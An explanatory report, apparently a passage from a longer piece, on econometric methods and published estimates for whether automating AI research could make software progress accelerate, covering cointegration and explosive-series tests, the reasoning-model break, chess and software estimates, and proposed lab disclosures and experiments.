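Econometricians call this polynomial cointegration, and Søren Johansen developed a version of his test for I(2) systems in the 1990s. Its advantage over the ordinary test is that lasting changes in growth make it possible to estimate φ separately from λ. But it has more parameters and needs reliable growth rates as well as levels. Individual efficiency estimates are already so noisy that the changes between them contain little usable information.

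### Why progress accelerates when r exceeds one

The number of human researchers does not depend directly on algorithmic efficiency, but the number of AI researchers does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what this does to the semi-endogenous model:

1. If AI does all the research, research input equals the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency: X = C × A.
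2. Putting this into the idea production function gives growth of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(φ−1).
3. Collecting the powers of A gives growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − (1−φ)).

With C fixed, if λ is greater than 1−φ, the exponent on A is positive and each improvement in efficiency speeds up further growth. Dividing by 1−φ turns this condition into r > 1, where r = λ/(1−φ). When r = 1 the growth rate is constant, and when r < 1 it falls over time. Ord uses r for λ + φ, which equals one at the same point but otherwise has different values.

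In the following table, 1−φ is 0.5 and efficiency is initially tripling every year. Each figure is the factor by which efficiency would grow in a year if the growth rate at that moment stayed constant.

| r | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.05 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 11.4 | About 510 |

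With r = 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 3.6 years, which no real process can reach. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, but even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Ord notes that the equation describes a growing number of equally intelligent workers. Laboratories could also make their systems more intelligent, so Ord treats the result as something like a lower bound.

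The substitution X = C × A is exact only when A measures the compute needed to run a model, but most published series measure the compute needed to train one. Ho and Whitfill note that the substitution works for these series only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training compute.

AI does not yet do all the research, so it is more realistic to assume that a 1 percent rise in A raises research input by f percent, where f is less than one. Progress then accelerates only if r × f is greater than one. If f is 0.5, for example, r would have to exceed two.

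### Explosive series

When r × f exceeds one, ln A is explosive, like a series with ρ above one, so it is neither I(1) nor I(2). Taking changes does not make such a series stationary. If ρ = 1.1, for example, deviations and changes both grow by 10 percent a period.

An ordinary Dickey-Fuller test can mislead here because its alternative hypothesis is that ρ is below one. An explosive series gives a statistic near or above zero, so the test does not reject a unit root and an economist might treat the series as I(1). The critical values of the Engle-Granger and Johansen tests assume that no series is explosive, so the results of those tests would be unreliable if one were.

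A right-tailed test uses the same regression but rejects a unit root when the statistic is unusually high. With fifty observations and an intercept, the 5 percent threshold is about zero. Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu (2011) used this test to look for a bubble in Nasdaq share prices in the 1990s. They ran it on the early data, reran it as they added each observation, and took the largest statistic. Taking the largest of many statistics makes a false rejection more likely, so the threshold rises to about 1.5. Phillips, Shuping Shi and Yu (2015) also varied the starting date, which helps when a series has several explosive episodes.

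Such a test might detect r = 1.5 within a few years, but not r = 1.05, where the yearly factor rises only from 3.0 to 3.3 in three years. A positive result would not prove that r is above one, because efficiency also accelerates if investors raise research spending at an increasing rate, even when r is 0.5. To rule this out, the test would have to cover a period in which compute and human staff grew steadily.

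Two explosive series can still have a stable relation. Bent Nielsen (2010) extended Johansen's framework to what he calls co-explosive series, which share an explosive part that cancels out in some combination. He and Tom Engsted (2012) applied the method to American share prices and dividends. With AI data, one would look for a combination of ln A and ln X that does not explode, but that combination might not contain r.

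### Mistaking feedback for the production function

With full automation and fixed compute, the number of AI researchers X equals compute C times efficiency A, so ln X − ln A equals ln C, which is constant. A regression of ln A on ln X would therefore give a slope of exactly one whether the true r was 0.5 or 2, because the slope reflects the effect of efficiency on the number of AI researchers rather than their effect on efficiency.

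Funding can have the same effect before automation is complete. Suppose investors raise research budgets by 1.5 percent whenever efficiency improves by 1 percent, and departures from this rule soon fade. The regression then gives a slope of 1/1.5, or 0.67, which an economist could easily mistake for a plausible r.

Two I(1) series can have only one stationary combination. If the production function shifts permanently whenever someone invents a new kind of model, while the funding rule stays stable, the estimated relation will be the funding rule. It will be the production function only if deviations from the production function die out while something independent of AI progress, such as the supply of chips, keeps changing research input.

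Reverse causality through business cycles has little effect on tests that use long national series, but in AI the reverse causality is itself a long-run relation, so a longer sample does not remove it.

The speed-of-adjustment coefficients offer a partial check. The relation looks like a funding rule if spending catches up after an unexpectedly good model, and like the production function if efficiency catches up after a jump in spending, though both probably happen.

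Another solution is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research input. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for computer chess and found none they trusted. They say feedback could bias their estimates in either direction. In AI, a power failure or chip shortage at one laboratory would reduce research input, but it would also shrink the laboratory's final training runs, and measured efficiency depends on their size.

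### The break at reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Most published tests for acceleration compare a straight line with a line that bends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the rate of progress on the index nearly doubled in April 2024, and that progress on METR's time horizons became 40 percent faster that October. Ho and colleagues' method often found accelerations in simulated data that had none. They acknowledge that it also assumes a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

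*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, removes a random fifth of the time-horizon data several thousand times. A bent line usually fits the remaining data better than a straight one, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves forecast four measures of AI capabilities. The curves include a straight line, a bent line, an exponential and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The paper fits each curve to the early data, measures the error of the curve's forecasts for the next six months, then adds an observation and repeats. The ECI, the logarithm of time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all show acceleration. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, shows none, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning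 models.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best forecasts on the three accelerating measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, including some that keep accelerating, so Epoch AI could not determine the form of growth. It describes its method for ranking the curves as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

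These results are weak evidence about r because the measures combine better algorithms with more compute. The timing is also evidence against feedback as the main cause. Progress sped up in 2024, but Anthropic estimates that its model led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research as late as February 2026. A new training method is a more likely explanation.

A break of this kind would still disrupt a cointegration test. If reasoning permanently raised efficiency for a given amount of research, the gap between the two series would shift permanently, and the test would probably miss a true relation. Allan Gregory and Bruce Hansen (1996) published a version of the Engle-Granger test that checks every possible break date. In long samples, its 5 percent threshold for a shift in level is about −4.6, compared with −3.3 without a break, so this version needs even more data. If deviations have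 a half-life of nine months, only about three half-lives have passed since September 2024.

### Estimates for chess and other software

Erdil and colleagues do not test for cointegration. They assume that the idea production function holds and look for the parameters that fit best. They describe three main methods:

- Regression explains the logarithm of efficiency growth by ln X and ln A. It fails if efficiency ever falls, so they did not use it for American TFP.
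- Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the equation and finds the parameters that make the observed path most probable. They used it for TFP and for the chess engine Stockfish, where they also allowed for sudden jumps.
- Bayesian estimation starts with a range of plausible parameters and narrows it with the data. They used it for four fields in which they had only an average growth rate.

For Stockfish, they converted chess ratings into efficiency, since a gain of 100 rating points is roughly equivalent to a doubling of computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform. The resulting data had daily figures for research input and 255 observations of efficiency.

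The last column of the table shows the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution under linear constraints.

| Field | r | Uncertainty | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TFP | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if λ is positive | 0.27 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
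| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90 percent intervals. Each estimate is based on only one growth rate per field, and much of its precision comes from the model. Before seeing any data, Erdil and colleagues gave r a 90 percent range of 0.03 to 37.5. A single growth rate narrowed this to 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, but it could not show whether the model was right.

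More basically, Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input makes the full model fit better than one in which λ = 0, so that progress continues regardless of research. They regard beating that model as a minimum standard for any such measure. The full model fails this test on American TFP, where the estimate of λ was negative in 6 of 100 resampled data sets, but passes it on Stockfish (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the Stockfish data, the full model made the remaining observations about 16 times as probable as the model without research did. They consider even this evidence weaker than they would like, because they could not correct for feedback.

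The Stockfish result also casts doubt on estimates for younger fields. Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth by its research input growth gives r = 2.4, nearly three times the 0.83 estimated from the full series. If r is 0.83, research input growing at 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent, but Stockfish was improving at 55 percent. On these estimates that growth was temporary, but using the ratio to estimate r assumes it was permanent. The Bayesian estimate for computer vision is almost the same as its ratio. If that ratio is too high by the same factor as the one for chess, r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.44.

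### Estimates for AI since 2025

Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models, with counts of papers as research input. Their central estimate of r is 1.89. Using OpenAI's combined staff and compute as the input instead gives 0.96, which is the ratio of yearly log growth in efficiency (about 1.1) to yearly log growth in the input (1.15).

They also consider what would happen if AI supplied unlimited labour but compute stayed fixed. If a 1 percent rise in labour raises research input by only a third of a percent, f is one third. Multiplying their estimates by f puts all of them below the threshold, and the estimate for language models becomes 0.63.

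Whether f would stay that high depends on how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour and compute are good substitutes. Another version assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. In that version, labour and compute are each nearly useless without the other, so extra AI researchers could not sustain an acceleration. The data do not show which version is right.

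Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that acceleration requires AI systems to become both cheaper to run on research tasks they can already do and able to do more of the tasks. If they only become cheaper, people remain a bottleneck on the other tasks, while new abilities alone spread the same compute over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed one for acceleration.

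Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. The capability estimate combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. On the fitted distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. After removing the part of horizon growth due to extra training compute, the return is 3.45, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22.

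Both returns exceed one in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an acceleration, because the simulations draw from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Better data on the growth of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

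The result depends on counting only staff as research input. Dividing the same efficiency growth by Ho and Whitfill's combined figure for staff and compute gives 0.80.

Two reports from the research organisation Forethought give similar ranges. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, argues that the returns could outweigh diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, simulates the consequences. The table includes their estimates as Tadepalli compiles them.

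| Estimate | r | Range | Research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI data | 0.96 | – | Staff and compute |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1 to 4 | Varies by field |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision research |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | – | Staff and compute |
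| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Staff |

Several of these estimates use the same studies of efficiency growth or the same figures for OpenAI's staff, so they are much less independent than a reader might assume from the number of rows. Nearly all are also ratios of growth rates, or close to such ratios, so they can be far too high if a field is still in its early burst of progress.

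Small differences in r have large effects near the threshold. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else became a bottleneck, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. If r were 0.96, the pace would slowly decline.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple every year, which gives r = 1, and ask how strong the feedback is today. They calculate that each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by 15 percent for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the ECI rose by 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is too high, but even if it is right, it amounts to only 9 percent per point. They expect the feedback to strengthen as models improve.

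### Priors and panels of software fields

A prior is a range of values that someone considers plausible before looking at the data. Davidson and Houlden rely on priors in their simulations. They find that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recently, and possibly more than ten times, but they warn against trusting the exact numbers. Priors let people reason about decisions that cannot wait for data. But if a prior puts substantial weight on values both above and below one, and the data barely narrow the range, the conclusion about acceleration comes mostly from the prior.

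Pooling several software fields would add evidence. With the central estimates of 1−φ from Erdil and colleagues, the half-life rule gives about 13 half-lives for their computer vision data from 2012 to 2022 and about 7 for their SAT solver data from 1997 to 2018. A time series covering that many half-lives could support some tests, but their data contain only one growth rate for each field. For older software, researchers could build the missing series by running every past version on the same set of problems.

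A panel would still have two weaknesses. The series are not independent, because neural networks and cheaper hardware improved many fields at once. The central estimates of r also range from 0.8 to 3.5. If these differences are real, a test that assumes a common slope could miss the relation in every field, and an average would be of little use for understanding language models.

### Records from inside laboratories

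AI companies could fix many of the measurement problems with data they already hold. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, separate counts of researchers and engineers, and spending on experiments and on AI systems that assist research. They also ask for total research spending, with a price index that each company would construct. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standardised form to governments and outside auditors.

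Old records may be more useful than new ones, because weekly figures from now on would not lengthen the time span. A laboratory could retrain small models at several scales, using its methods from every quarter since 2020, and measure how efficiency changed. That would replace an assumed constant growth rate with more than 20 observations.

Records would also show what produced the gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, research input should include spending on data, which none of the estimates of r includes separately.

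Companies have reasons to keep these figures secret. According to the website Globaia, METR thinks that, after Anthropic's redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Even complete records would not show whether research drives efficiency or efficiency attracts research money.

### Experiments that vary research compute

A randomised experiment can separate the two directions of causation. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. Because the budgets are random, past success cannot explain the differences. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well. AI agents could replace some of the human teams to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

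Such an experiment estimates λ and the relative importance of labour and compute. If doubling both makes efficiency grow 1.4 times as fast, λ is about 0.5. The experiment does not estimate r, because r also depends on how much harder research becomes as the field advances, and the difficulty barely changes over a few months of work.

A different experiment could estimate φ by giving equal budgets to some teams that start from an old method and others that start from a new one. Suppose the new method is eight times as efficient, and the same effort improves it a quarter as fast. Then 8^(φ−1) = 1/4, so 1−φ is 0.67. With λ = 0.5, r would be 0.75. But people and AI systems both know what came after the old method, so progress from it would look too easy and the estimate of 1−φ would be too large.

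*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, another LessWrong post, argues that experiments in the next year or two are unlikely to settle the matter. Current AI systems cannot do every part of the research, so they will run into diminishing returns even if a system that could do everything would not. This is a strong objection to using today's AI agents to predict full automation. It applies less to experiments with human teams, which can measure λ and the need for compute as before.

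Scale is another obstacle. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an improvement works in the largest models requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. Cheaper experiments on small models would measure the returns to research only at small scale, and the gains from some of the most important innovations have depended on scale.
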